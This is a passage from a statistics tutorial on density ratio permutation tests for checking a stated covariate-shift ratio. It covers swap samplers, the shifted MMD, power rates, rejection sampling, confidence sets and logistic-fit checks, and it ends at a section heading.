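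We then compute the statistic on each of them. The resulting $H + 1$ numbers are exchangeable too, so if there are no ties, the real one is equally likely to have any rank. The p-value is its rank from the top divided by $H + 1$. With $H = 99$, a p-value of 0.05 or less means the real statistic is among the top five of 100, which has probability 5%. Ties can only raise the p-value. Since the argument holds for every set of pooled values, it also holds on average over them.

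The argument does not require large samples, and $T$ can be any function of the two groups. $T$ can also depend on the pooled inputs, so the analyst may set a kernel's width from them before testing. But if the analyst chooses a statistic that measures spread because the real groups differ most in spread, the software must repeat the selection procedure on every copy.

The guarantee requires independent observations and a ratio fixed in advance. The proof does not cover the error introduced by estimating the ratio. The derivation also assumes that $r$ is positive. If $r$ is zero over some region, a single deployment input there shows that the stated ratio is wrong, without any test. If no deployment input falls there, the analyst can drop the training inputs from that region and test the ratio on the remaining data.

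The proof limits false rejections but doesn't establish how often the test catches a wrong ratio. That power depends on the statistic, and Kim and Kim (2026) study it for the difference in means under non-uniform permutations in *When Do Generalized Permutation Tests Achieve Optimal Power?*

With $H = 99$ copies, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, and it varies from run to run. If the exact p-value is 0.05, the simulated one has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so two people with the same data could easily reach different decisions. Drawing 9,999 copies reduces the standard deviation to about 0.002.

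### Drawing reshufflings by swapping pairs

With 250 points in each group there are about $10^{149}$ possible splits, far too many to list. Uniform shuffles are easy to draw, and *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* shows how to use them by moving the weights into the p-value. Bordino and Berrett rejected this because it needs an extremely large number of permutations. The running example shows why. Across uniform shuffles, the logarithm of the product of $r$ has a standard deviation of about 9, so one shuffle can easily have ten thousand times the weight of another, and a few shuffles would have nearly all the total weight.

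They instead adapt a sampler that Berrett and colleagues published in 2020 for a test of conditional independence. It starts from some split and changes it gradually. In each step, the sampler

- pairs training points at random with deployment points, using each point at most once and forming as many pairs as the smaller group allows;
- looks at each pair separately, with $x$ the point now in training and $y$ the point now in deployment, and swaps them with probability

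$$\frac{r(x)}{r(x)+r(y)}.$$

Suppose $r(x) = x$ and a pair consists of the points 0.1 and 0.9. If 0.1 is in training, the sampler swaps them with probability 0.1. If 0.9 is in training, it swaps them with probability 0.9. In both cases 0.9 ends up in deployment with probability 0.9, which matches the sampling law for two points.

To see that repeated swaps lead to the right law for the whole pool, compare a split with the one obtained by swapping a single pair. Let $R$ be the product of $r$ over all the other deployment points. The first split has probability proportional to $R\,r(y)$ and the second to $R\,r(x)$. Multiplying each by the probability of moving to the other gives

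$$R\,r(y)\cdot\frac{r(x)}{r(x)+r(y)} = R\,r(x)\cdot\frac{r(y)}{r(x)+r(y)}.$$

So under the sampling law, moves from the first split to the second are as common as moves back. A process with this property is *reversible*, and it leaves the law unchanged. The process is still reversible when many pairs swap at once, because the pairs in a step do not overlap and the pairing ignores the values. Since $r$ is positive, the process can reach any split from any other, so the sampling law is the only law it leaves unchanged.

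Other swap rules work, provided that the probability of a swap divided by the probability of the reverse swap equals $r(x)/r(y)$. Bordino and Berrett use one in their proofs. The first version of their paper states the condition as the odds of swapping versus not swapping, which only the rule above satisfies. They also point out that exchanging the roles of the two samples and replacing $r$ with $1/r$ leaves the swap probabilities unchanged. An analyst whose software defines the ratio the other way round can therefore relabel the groups and get the same test.

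### Why few steps are enough for validity

Samplers of this kind normally need many steps before their output follows the target distribution. The DRPT does not, because if the hypothesis is true, the real split already follows that distribution. Each step preserves the distribution, so the output still follows it after any number of steps.

The p-value also requires the copies and the real data to be exchangeable, which doesn't follow from each copy having the right distribution. If the analyst ran the sampler $H$ times from the real data, for $S$ steps each time, every copy would be $S$ steps from the data but $2S$ steps from every other copy. The data would then sit at the centre of the copies, and some statistics would detect this even when the stated ratio is correct.

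In the *star-shaped* scheme, which Besag and Clifford introduced in 1989, the analyst runs the sampler for $S$ steps from the real data and calls the result the hub. The analyst then runs the sampler $H$ times from the hub, independently and for $S$ steps each, to produce the copies. The hub does not enter the p-value.

Now the real data and the copies are all $S$ steps from the hub. The first run went towards the hub and the others went away from it, but the process is reversible, so a run has the same distribution in either direction. The whole procedure therefore has the same distribution as drawing the hub from the sampling law and then making $H + 1$ independent runs outwards, one of which produces the real data. Given the hub and the pooled values, the real split and the copies are independent draws from one distribution, so they are exchangeable again and the p-value is valid even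 with $S = 1$.

Too few steps do reduce power. If hardly any pairs have swapped, the copies resemble the real data, so their statistics are close to the real one even if the stated ratio is badly wrong. If no pairs have swapped, every copy's statistic ties with the real one and the p-value is 1.

The number of steps needed depends on the ratio. In the running example with equal groups, a deployment input at 0.9 moves to the training group with probability about one third in each step, so its original position soon stops mattering. The ratio $r(x) = e^{50x}$ instead concentrates deployment inputs in a narrow band just below 1. Few training inputs are then likely to replace a deployment input, so one at 1 moves with probability of only about 1.4% per step. With $S = 50$, there is about a 25% chance that it never moves in the 100 steps between the data and a copy.

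Bordino and Berrett used $S = 50$ and $H = 99$ in their simulations, and these are also the defaults in their R package, *Density Ratio Permutation Test* (Bordino and Berrett, 2025). For a strongly peaked ratio, it makes sense to check $S$ first by starting the sampler from an arbitrary split of the pooled inputs and seeing how many steps the statistic takes to settle. The guarantee still holds after this check because the check doesn't use the real groups. It would not hold if the analyst tried several values of $S$ on the real data and kept the smallest p-value.

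### Inputs with finitely many values

If the inputs take only a few values, the analyst can skip the swaps. Suppose each category $j = 0, \dots, J$ has stated ratio $r_j$ and contains $t_j$ points from the pool. A reshuffling can change only the number $w_j$ of those points that are in deployment, and the $w_j$ must add up to $n_g$.

Every split with these counts has the same weight, $\prod_j r_j^{w_j}$. The number of such splits is $\prod_j \binom{t_j}{w_j}$, because there are $\binom{t_j}{w_j}$ ways to choose which points of category $j$ go to deployment. Multiplying the two gives

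$$P(w_0,\dots,w_J) \propto \prod_{j=0}^{J}\binom{t_j}{w_j}\,r_j^{\,w_j}.$$

This is *Fisher's noncentral hypergeometric distribution*. With equal $r_j$ it is the ordinary hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing coloured balls from an urn without replacement. Standard software samples from it directly, so there is no $S$ to choose. The copies are also independent given the totals, whereas copies from the star-shaped scheme are somewhat correlated because they share a hub.

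With two categories, only the odds ratio $r_1/r_0$ matters. The running example supplies a case if we record only whether each input exceeds 0.5. Half of the training inputs do, and three quarters of the deployment inputs, so the odds are 1 in training and 3 in deployment, and the correct odds ratio is 3. Suppose there are ten inputs in each group and 11 ones among the 20. If $w$ of the ones are in deployment, so are $10 - w$ of the nine zeros, and

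$$P(w) \propto \binom{11}{w}\binom{9}{10-w}\,3^{w}.$$

| Ones in deployment | Number of splits | Splits × $3^w$ | Probability, ordinary shuffling | Probability, odds ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 6,446 | 164,868 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 27,720 | 2,245,320 | 0.150 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 58,212 | 14,145,516 | 0.315 | 0.084 |
| 6 | 58,212 | 42,436,548 | 0.315 | 0.251 |
| 7 | 27,720 | 60,623,640 | 0.150 | 0.359 |
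| 8 | 5,940 | 38,972,340 | 0.032 | 0.231 |
| 9 | 495 | 9,743,085 | 0.003 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 11 | 649,539 | below 0.001 | 0.004 |

The stated ratio moves the centre of the distribution from 5.5 ones to about 6.9. A one-sided test can count a low number of ones in deployment as evidence against the ratio. The probability of six or fewer is 0.35, so observing six is no reason to doubt an odds ratio of 3, even though the odds ratio in such a sample would be only 1.5. The probability of four or fewer is 0.014, which is low enough to reject at the 5% level. A common two-sided test adds every outcome that is no more likely than the observed one. When four ones are observed, this adds the outcome of ten ones and raises the p-value to 0.018.

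The table also shows that ordinary shuffling would mislead here. It gives every permutation equal weight, so eight or more ones have probability 0.035 and a one-sided test of equal populations would reject. With an odds ratio of 3 the probability is 0.29, which is not grounds for rejecting that ratio.

Twenty yes-or-no observations give the test little power, though. If the stated ratio were $r(x) = x^2$, seven eighths of deployment inputs would be expected to exceed 0.5, an odds ratio of 7. Six or fewer ones would then have probability 0.09, so the test would not reject either ratio on a sample with six ones.

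Grouping a continuous input like this can also make the odds ratio depend on the training density $f$. The odds ratio of 3 is the average of $2x$ over the upper half of the range divided by its average over the lower half, and both averages are taken under $f$, which is known here to be uniform. When $f$ is unknown and $r$ varies within the groups, the stated ratio does not determine the odds ratio, so an analyst is better off testing the ungrouped inputs.

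Bordino and Berrett applied the discrete version to police records of stop-and-frisk searches in New York. Among stops for suspected criminal possession of a weapon, they looked at whether officers had found one. They tested a range of odds ratios from 0.1 to 7 rather than a single stated value, and the values they did not reject form a confidence set. For 2011 and 2012, with 82,626 records of Black people and 6,383 of White people, the set contained values between 5 and 6, so the odds of finding a weapon were five to six times as high for White people as for Black people. For 2015 and 2016, with only 2,298 and 138 records, it contained values between 2 and 4. They read the first result as support for an earlier estimate that Black people who were frisked were about five times less likely to have a weapon. That estimate is a ratio of probabilities rather than odds, but the two ratios are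 close when weapons are rare.

### Redrawing the labels

We can also view the sampling law as redrawing the values' group labels while the values stay in place, instead of moving values between groups. This view connects the law to the domain classifier.

If the stated ratio is correct and scaled so that it averages 1 over training inputs, a domain classifier should put the odds that an input $x$ comes from deployment at $(n_g/n_f)\,r(x)$. Let $e(x)$ be the corresponding probability. Draw a label $d_i$ for each pooled input independently, with 1 for deployment, and keep the result only if exactly $n_g$ labels are 1. The probability of a particular set of labels is then proportional to

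$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} e(z_i)^{d_i}\big(1-e(z_i)\big)^{1-d_i} \;\propto\; \prod_{i:\,d_i=1}\frac{e(z_i)}{1-e(z_i)} = \Big(\frac{n_g}{n_f}\Big)^{n_g}\prod_{i:\,d_i=1} r(z_i).$$

The first step divides by the product of $1 - e(z_i)$ over the whole pool, which does not depend on the labels. The power of $n_g/n_f$ is also the same for every permitted set of labels, so only the product of $r$ over the deployment points remains. This is the DRPT's sampling law, called the *conditional Bernoulli distribution* because it describes independent yes-or-no draws conditional on their total. So the DRPT in effect tests whether the real labels look like labels drawn with the classifier odds that the stated ratio implies.

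Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic (2026) resample this way in *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* to compare the distribution of outcomes given the inputs in two populations. They call the classifier's probability the propensity score, a term from causal inference. They credit the resampling scheme to Rosenbaum (1984) and the fixed-count distribution to Chen and Liu (1997). They prove that when the propensity score is known, the type I error is at most the chosen level at any sample size, as in the DRPT.

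Both tests must fix the group sizes. The real data have exactly $n_g$ deployment inputs, so copies with 240 or 263 of them would not be exchangeable with the data. Fixing the sizes also lets the DRPT use a ratio known only up to a constant, because the constant cancels. If the sizes could vary, doubling $r$ would double every point's odds of being labeled deployment and put too many points in that group. Moskvichev and colleagues mention an earlier test, by Park and colleagues in 2021, that redrew labels without fixing the group sizes.

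Thinking in terms of labels also suggests better ways to draw the copies. The simplest follows the definition directly, drawing all the labels independently and starting again whenever the total is wrong. In the running example with 250 inputs per group, about one attempt in 27 would succeed, so this method is practical.

Moskvichev and colleagues use dynamic programming in their experiments, which wastes no draws. Let $E(i,k)$ be the total weight of all ways to choose $k$ deployment points from the first $i$ points in the pool. A choice either leaves out point $i$ or includes it, so

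$$E(i,k) = E(i-1,k) + r(z_i)\,E(i-1,k-1).$$

This starts from $E(0,0) = 1$ and fills a table of totals. The sampler then works backward through the points. It places the last point in deployment with probability $r(z_N)\,E(N-1,n_g-1)/E(N,n_g)$, reduces the number of remaining places by one if it placed the point there, and moves to the point before it. In the six-point example with $r(x) = x$, the totals are $E(5,2) = 2.17$ and $E(6,3) = 2.859$, so the last point, 0.9, goes to deployment with probability $0.9 \times 2.17/2.859 = 0.68$.

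These draws are exact and independent, so the number of swap steps no longer matters. They can also take less computation. For 250 inputs per group, the table has about 125,000 entries, and each copy then needs 500 random decisions. The star-shaped scheme with $S = 50$ and $H = 99$ needs 1.25 million swap decisions. For very large samples, the star-shaped scheme takes less computation. With 100,000 inputs per group, the table would have 20 billion entries, while the star-shaped scheme would make 500 million swap decisions.

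### Testing two populations from biased samples

Weighted permutations are older than the DRPT. Kang and Nelson (2009), in *Permutation tests from biased samples for the equality of two distributions*, started from a different problem, which was to test whether two populations were the same when the sample from each had a known bias.

Suppose two clinics draw on populations with densities $u$ and $v$. The first accepts patients with probability proportional to $w_1(x)$ and the second with probability proportional to $w_2(x)$. The densities of the accepted patients are then $f \propto w_1 u$ and $g \propto w_2 v$. If $u = v$, then $g/f$ is proportional to $w_2/w_1$. When both selection weights are positive, the converse also holds, so testing $u = v$ is the same as testing the stated ratio $r = w_2/w_1$.

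Kang and Nelson, like Bordino and Berrett, generate permutations with unequal probabilities. They use these permutations to estimate exact p-values with manageable simulation error, and also derive large-sample tests based on the normal distribution. According to Bordino and Berrett, the earlier analysis of the sampler's validity and power is asymptotic. Their own sampler leaves the target distribution unchanged at every step, so together with the star-shaped scheme it gives a valid p-value at any sample size.

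A rejection also means something different in each setting. Kang and Nelson take the selection weights as known, so they conclude that the populations differ. Someone who knows that both clinics serve the same population would conclude from the same p-value that the stated selection rule is wrong. The two samples are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because a change in $v$ and a change in $w_2$ can produce exactly the same $g$. Checking the second clinic's admission records against its stated rule could show which one is right.

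## Choosing the test statistic and knowing what the test can find

The DRPT controls the type I error with any statistic, so the choice of statistic affects only power, but a poor choice can remove the power altogether. Suppose an analyst states $r(x) = x^2$ in the running example, has 250 inputs in each group, and uses the ordinary MMD between the two groups. The copies divide the pool according to $x^2$, so their deployment and training means are about 0.26 apart, while the real means are only 0.17 apart. The MMD is therefore larger in almost every copy than in the real data, so the p-value is close to 1 and the test does not reject the wrong ratio.

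A better statistic measures how far the data are from what the stated ratio predicts.

### What the stated ratio predicts

Reshuffling moves points between the groups but leaves the pool alone. So we look for a training density $h$ that fits the stated ratio and gives the same pool as the real data. If $h$ is the training density, the deployment density has to be $\lambda r h$, where the constant $\lambda$ makes it integrate to 1. The pool stays the same if

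$$n_f\,h(x) + n_g\,\lambda r(x)h(x) = n_f f(x) + n_g\,g(x),$$

and solving for $h$ gives

$$h(x) = \frac{n_f f(x) + n_g\,g(x)}{n_f + \lambda n_g r(x)}.$$

Bordino and Berrett prove that the right-hand side integrates to 1 for exactly one $\lambda$, because its integral falls steadily from $1 + n_g/n_f$ towards 0 as $\lambda$ rises from 0. They also prove that the training groups of the copies approach this $h$ in large samples if $r$ is bounded above and away from zero.

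For $r(x) = x^2$ and equal sample sizes in the running example, $\lambda$ is about 3.56.

| Input $x$ | Real training density $f$ | Predicted, $h$ | Real deployment density $g$ | Predicted, $\lambda r h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.23 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 2.00 | 2.34 |

In every row, the two real densities add up to the same total as the two predicted ones. The stated ratio is wrong only in how it splits that total, assigning too few of the large inputs to training and too many to deployment.

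### The shifted MMD

The stated ratio is correct exactly when $f = h$. Subtracting the formula for $h$ from $f$ gives

$$f(x) - h(x) = \frac{\lambda r(x)f(x) - g(x)}{n_f/n_g + \lambda r(x)}.$$

The *shifted MMD* is the MMD between $f$ and $h$. Nobody has a sample from $h$, but the right-hand side contains only $f$ and $g$, so averages over the two real populations are enough. Define the weights

$$a(x) = \frac{\lambda r(x)}{n_f/n_g + \lambda r(x)}, \qquad b(x) = \frac{1}{n_f/n_g + \lambda r(x)}.$$

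With $X, X'$ drawn from $f$ and $Z, Z'$ from $g$, the squared shifted MMD is

$$E[a(X)a(X')k(X,X')] + E[b(Z)b(Z')k(Z,Z')] - 2E[a(X)b(Z)k(X,Z)].$$

For a sample, give each pooled point $z_i$ the coefficient $c_i = a(z_i)/n_f$ if it is in training and $c_i = -b(z_i)/n_g$ if it is in deployment. The estimate is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_i\,c_j\,k(z_i,z_j).$$

The sample version of $\lambda$ is the number $\hat\lambda$ for which the terms $n_f/(n_f + \hat\lambda n_g r(z_i))$ sum to $n_f over the pool. It does not depend on the group labels, so the analyst computes it once for all copies. Bordino and Berrett mostly use a variant of the test statistic that omits the terms with $i = j$, which made almost no difference to power in their simulations with four categories.

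If the stated ratio is right, the weight $a(x)$ is the probability that a domain classifier should give to deployment at $x$, and the weight $b(x)$ is $n_g/n_f$ times the probability of training. Each point is therefore weighted according to how likely it was to land in the other group. In the six-point example with $r(x) = x$, $\hat\lambda$ is 2.13. The training inputs 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 get weights of 0.18, 0.46 and 0.52, and the deployment inputs 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 get 0.44, 0.37 and 0.34. Both sets add up to 1.15 before rounding.

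The denominators also limit the influence of any one point. Lee and colleagues use a similar quantity without the denominators, so a training point's weight is the ratio itself. For normal inputs whose mean moves from 0 to 1, a training input of 4 has weight 33 in their version and 0.97 in the shifted MMD with equal sample sizes.

If $r = 1$, then $\lambda = 1$ and $h$ is the pooled density, so $f - h = \frac{n_g}{n_f+n_g}(f - g)$. The squared shifted MMD is therefore the ordinary squared MMD times $n_g^2/(n_f+n_g)^2$, which is a quarter when the samples are equal in size. This constant multiplies the statistic equally for the real data and the copies, so the p-value is the same as in an ordinary MMD permutation test.

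### When more data will expose a wrong ratio

A test is *consistent* if its power against any fixed wrong ratio approaches 1 as the samples grow. Bordino and Berrett prove this for the shifted MMD under four conditions:

- the stated ratio lies between two positive constants;
- $n_f/n_g$ settles at a positive value, so neither sample outgrows the other;
- the kernel is bounded and its functions can approximate every bounded continuous function, with a technical limit on the size of the class;
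- there are enough copies, which at the 5% level means more than 19.

This is because the copies' training groups approach $h$, so their statistics shrink to zero, while the real statistic approaches the distance between $f$ and $h$, which is positive if the ratio is wrong.

The running example fails the first condition, because $2x$ is zero at $x = 0$. The theorem's conditions are only sufficient, so the test may well still be consistent. A cautious analyst can drop all inputs below 0.1 from both groups. The ratio then lies between 0.2 and 2, and the hypothesis has the same form on the remaining range. This removes about 10% of the training inputs and 1% of the deployment inputs, and the test can no longer detect errors in the ratio at inputs below 0.1.

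Consistency does not tell anyone how much data they need. For that, Bordino and Berrett measure the error of a stated ratio by the square root of $\int (f-h)^2$, which is about 0.18 for $x^2$ in the running example. They then ask how large this distance must be for a test to detect it reliably, whatever form the error takes. The answer depends on $d$, the number of covariates, and on $s$, the smoothness of $f - h$, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. With samples of similar size $n$ and a ratio between two positive constants, the smallest reliably detectable distance is proportional to

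$$n^{-2s/(4s+d)}.$$

The DRPT achieves this rate if the kernel's width shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/(4s+d)}$. For whole-number $s$, the rate is provably *minimax optimal*, meaning that no test with the same type I error can improve on it.

The rate gets much worse as covariates are added. For $s = 2$:

| Covariates $d$ | $n^{-2s/(4s+d)}$ at $n = 1{,}000$ | Factor by which $n$ must grow to halve the detectable distance |
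|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 0.14 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 23 |
| 81 | 0.73 | 5 million |

The middle column leaves out an unknown constant that may change with $d$, so the last column is the safer guide. With 81 covariates, it is unrealistic to collect enough data to find small errors of arbitrary form. Simple errors, such as a wrong mean for one covariate, are still easy to find with a statistic designed to detect them.

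### Kernel width and narrow errors

In their simulations, Bordino and Berrett set the kernel's width by the *median heuristic*, which uses the typical distance between pooled points. As the sample grows, that distance approaches a fixed value, but the width in their optimality proof keeps shrinking. With one covariate and $s = 2$, the width in the proof falls by 64% when $n$ rises from 250 to 25,000.

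The difference matters because a kernel gives little weight to variation on scales much finer than its width. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur (2026), in *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing*, explain that an ordinary MMD test with a fixed kernel is not minimax optimal because two populations can differ mainly in rapid oscillations that the kernel suppresses. They show that for some kernels, including the Laplace kernel, a second remedy also works: keeping the width fixed and amplifying the suppressed variation in the statistic by an amount that grows with the sample size.

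An analyst rarely knows $s$, and so cannot calculate the best width. For tests of equal populations, Li and Yuan (2019), in *On the Optimality of Gaussian Kernel Based Nonparametric Tests against Smooth Alternatives*, suggest choosing the width from the data and prove that this loses at most a factor involving $\log\log n$, which is only 2.6 at a million observations. An analyst can also run the test at several widths and reject if any of the test statistics passes a specially chosen cut-off. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) reports a similar guarantee for this approach.

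The DRPT can use the same idea. The analyst computes the shifted MMD at several widths, divides each by its standard deviation across the real data and all the copies, and takes the largest value. Doing this for the real data and every copy keeps the p-value valid. However, Li and Yuan's optimality result is for equal populations and does not automatically extend to a ratio that varies.

Even a well-chosen MMD may miss a very local error. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) compared several statistics in ordinary permutation tests. The MMD did best when the populations differed by a smooth perturbation. Another experiment added a narrow bump, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to an exponentially decaying energy spectrum from particle physics. With 1,000 points in each sample, the MMD had low power against small bumps. The best single statistic was DrMMD,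 a version of the MMD that amplifies fine variation. A stated ratio can also be wrong only in a narrow range, for instance if a clinic follows its referral rule except for patients with scores between 0.80 and 0.81.

The statistic also matters when the inputs are discrete. Bordino and Berrett ran a simulation with four categories, stated ratios of 1, 3, 3 and 10, and 250 inputs per group. The errors in the ratio affected only the last two categories. They compared the shifted MMD, using a kernel that equals 1 for identical values and 0 otherwise, with a statistic that compares each category's odds against the first category. The odds-based statistic had much less power. One likely cause is that every comparison used the first category's count, which was noisy because only about six of the 250 deployment inputs were expected to fall in that category.

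### Why not resample and use an ordinary test?

If the stated ratio $r$ is bounded, the analyst can use a simpler test based on *rejection sampling*. The analyst keeps each training input with probability $r(x)$ divided by the maximum of $r$. If the ratio is right, the remaining inputs have density $g$, and an ordinary MMD permutation test can compare them with the deployment inputs.

Bordino and Berrett compared rejection sampling with the DRPT. The training and deployment inputs were normal with mean 0 and variances 1 and 1/9, except for a share of the deployment inputs, rising from zero to 20%, that was drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Without this contamination, the stated ratio $r(x) = e^{-4x^2}$ is correct up to a constant. In a second version, the deployment variance was 1/3 and the stated ratio was $e^{-x^2}$. Each group had 250 inputs, and the DRPT used 99 copies,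 50 sampler steps and a Gaussian kernel. They repeated each setting 500 times. The DRPT had more power than rejection sampling in both versions, and again in the simulation with four categories.

Rejection sampling loses power because it throws data away. On average, it keeps a fraction of the training inputs equal to 1 divided by the maximum of the true ratio.

| Setting | Share kept | Training inputs left out of 250 |
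|---|---|---|
| Normal, $r \propto e^{-4x^2}$ | 0.33 | 83 |
| Running example, $r \propto x$ | 0.50 | 125 |
| Four categories, $r = (1, 3, 3, 10)$ | 0.54 | 134 |
| Normal, $r \propto e^{-x^2}$ | 0.58 | 144 |

The DRPT also gives many of these inputs small weights, but it doesn't discard any. Rejection sampling also adds noise, so two analysts with the same data will keep different inputs. It doesn't work at all if the ratio has no upper bound, as when the mean of a normal distribution moves from 0 to 1.

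Unbounded ratios need a different scheme. In *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts*, Thams, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2021) draw a smaller set of distinct points, choosing each possible set with probability proportional to the product of its points' ratios, and apply an ordinary test to it. They prove that this preserves the test's large-sample error rate and power if the squared ratio has a finite average and the resample grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, which is 100 for 10,000 training inputs. For any resampling scheme whose resample grows faster than $\sqrt n$ by some power of $n$, they construct a case in which the test rejects a true hypothesis almost every time as $n$ grows. Many problems are milder than this worst case, and they also suggest a way to use the data to choose a larger resample size.

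Unlike the DRPT, their method can test a hypothesis about the deployment population without deployment data, provided that the ratio is known. An analyst could use it to ask which of two models will rank cases better after a covariate shift.

### Are nearly constant ratios the hardest to test?

In the normal simulations, the DRPT had more power with the stated ratio $e^{-4x^2}$ than with the flatter $e^{-x^2}$. In a simulation on the unit square, power was also higher for $r(x_1,x_2) = 4x_1x_2$ than for $r(x_1,x_2) = 2x_1$, which is constant in the second input. Bordino and Berrett conjecture that nearly constant ratios are the hardest to test. They compare this to testing whether a sample comes from a known density, where the uniform density is the hardest case.

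The normal simulations are weak evidence for this, because the same contamination would be easier to see in any test when the variance is 1/9 than when it is 1/3. With a variance of 1/9, 0.1% of deployment inputs should exceed 1, and 20% contamination raises this to 7.5%. With a variance of 1/3, the same contamination raises the share from 4.2% to 10.7%.

The evidence from yes-or-no data is more careful. Here the stated ratio is a single odds ratio $r$. Write $f_1$ and $g_1$ for the rates of 1s in the two populations, and $f_0$ and $g_0$ for the rates of 0s. Bordino and Berrett measure the error by

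$$\left|\frac{g_1f_0}{\sqrt r} - \sqrt r\,f_1g_0\right|$$

and prove that no test can reliably detect errors below a bound proportional to $\sqrt r/(1+r)$. The bound is highest at $r = 1$, and at $r = 10$ it is 43% lower. In simulations with 500 inputs per group and errors of equal size by this measure, power rose as $r$ moved away from 1 in either direction.

But the ranking depends on the measure. Suppose an analyst believes that half of the training inputs are 1s and states an odds ratio that fits the deployment rate under that belief. If 60% of the training inputs are actually 1s, the training odds are 1.5 instead of 1, so the stated odds ratio is off by a factor of 1.5. With 500 inputs per group, the test has about 90% power if the stated odds ratio is 1 and about 60% if it is 10, using a normal approximation.

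For an analyst who cares about being wrong by a given factor, the constant ratio is the easier one to test here.

### From a test to a confidence set

Sometimes an analyst knows the form of a ratio but not one of its parameters, such as the exponent $\theta$ in $r(x) = x^\theta$. The analyst can then test each value in a range at the 5% level and keep the set of values that the test does not reject. If one of the tested values is correct, the test rejects it at most 5% of the time, so the set contains it at least 95% of the time. The analyst does not need to correct for the number of values tested, because the set misses the correct value only when the test rejects that value.

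Such a set shows how little a non-rejection may mean. In the earlier sample of ten inputs per group, six deployment inputs and five training inputs were above 0.5. With 2.5% in each tail, the test does not reject odds ratios from about 0.19 to 12.4. That range includes the correct value of 3, but also 1, which means no shift, and 7, which $r(x) = x^2$ implies.

The New York stop-and-frisk sets were narrower because the samples were larger. They ran from 5 to 6 for 2011 and 2012, and from 2 to 4 for 2015 and 2016. If each set misses its true value at most 5% of the time, both contain their true values at least 90% of the time. The sets do not overlap, which is evidence that the odds ratio fell. Bordino and Berrett suggest that frisking or stopping practices may have changed.

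The data can't confirm that explanation, because a change in which neighbourhoods the police patrolled could also move a citywide odds ratio, even if officers applied the same standards as before. The 95% figure also assumes independent records, but stops by the same officer, or of the same person, may be related. The functional form can't be wrong, however, because some odds ratio always fits two populations with yes-or-no data.

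That risk does exist in their other example, which uses the Stroop effect. People are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. The data give two times for each of 131 people, one for matching words and one for mismatched words. Bordino and Berrett took the matching times as $f$ and the mismatched times as $g$, and tested ratios of the form $e^{y/\eta}$ for $\eta$ from 0.01 to 0.3, where $y$ is the standardised time. The test did not reject values near 0.2. At $\eta = 0.2$, the ratio rises by a factor of about 148 for each unit of $y$.

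This result means the data are compatible with an exponential ratio, but other forms might fit as well or better. If the true ratio is not exponential, no value of $\eta$ is correct, so the 95% coverage guarantee does not apply. Even then, the test can fail to reject some values when the sample is small.

The design also violates the DRPT's assumption that the samples are independent. Both times come from the same people, and someone who is slow on one task is probably slow on the other, so the guarantee does not apply to this set. An analyst could restore independence by splitting the 131 people at random and using the matching times from one half and the mismatched times from the other, but this would discard half the data.

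## Other checks of a stated ratio, and monitoring one over time

A stated ratio fixes the probabilities that a domain classifier should return, so an analyst can also check it with tests built for yes-or-no outcomes. If $g = \lambda r f$, the classifier's probability of deployment is

$$e(x) = P(D=1\mid x) = \frac{\lambda n_g\,r(x)}{n_f + \lambda n_g\,r(x)}.$$

If $r$ averages 1 over the training population, then $\lambda = 1$. Otherwise the analyst can use the $\hat\lambda$ from the shifted MMD, which makes these probabilities sum to $n_g$ over the pool. Conversely, if the labels follow $e(x)$ at every input, the odds formula returns $r$ up to a constant. Testing the ratio is therefore the same as testing the fit of this classifier, which is a logistic regression whose log-odds are $\log r(x)$ plus an intercept, the only free parameter.

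### Hosmer–Lemeshow and Stute–Zhu

The *Hosmer–Lemeshow test* sorts the pooled inputs by predicted probability and cuts them into $G$ groups of equal size, usually ten. In each group it compares the observed number of deployment inputs, $o_j$, with the sum of the predicted probabilities, $e_j$. The statistic is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{G}\frac{(o_j-e_j)^2}{m_j\,\bar e_j(1-\bar e_j)},$$

where $m_j$ is the size of group $j$ and $\bar e_j = e_j/m_j$. Suppose an analyst states $r(x) = x^2$ in the running example, with 250 inputs from each population, and uses five groups of 100.

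| Inputs in the group | Deployment inputs predicted by $x^2$ | Deployment inputs on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.31 | 10.4 | 23.4 |
| 0.31 to 0.52 | 38.3 | 45.4 |
| 0.52 to 0.70 | 57.3 | 55.1 |
| 0.70 to 0.86 | 68.5 | 61.0 |
| 0.86 to 1 | 75.5 | 65.0 |

Counts equal to those in the last column give a statistic of about 29. For an ordinary fitted logistic regression, the statistic is usually compared with a chi-square distribution with $G-2$ degrees of freedom. Here the analyst fits only the constant, so the right number is $G-1$, and the 5% cut-off for five groups is 9.5. The test would almost certainly reject $x^2$. The result can depend on how the software forms the groups, and *A cautionary note about assessing the fit of logistic regression models* warns that common packages apply the test in different ways.

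The *Stute–Zhu test* does not group the inputs. It orders them by predicted log-odds and adds up the residuals (label minus predicted probability). If the ratio is right, the running total $C_k$ fluctuates around zero. With $x^2$ in the example, it rises to about 20 near $x = 0.56$, more than four standard deviations from zero, and then falls back, because low inputs come from deployment more often than predicted and high inputs less often. The statistic is $\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_k C_k^2$, where $N$ is the size of the pool.

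For a fitted regression, the p-value comes from a bootstrap. The software repeatedly draws new labels from the fitted probabilities, refits the model and recomputes the statistic. A stated ratio needs no refitting. The analyst can redraw the labels with the DRPT's sampling law, which makes the p-value valid at any sample size, both for this statistic and for Hosmer–Lemeshow.

### How the tests compare

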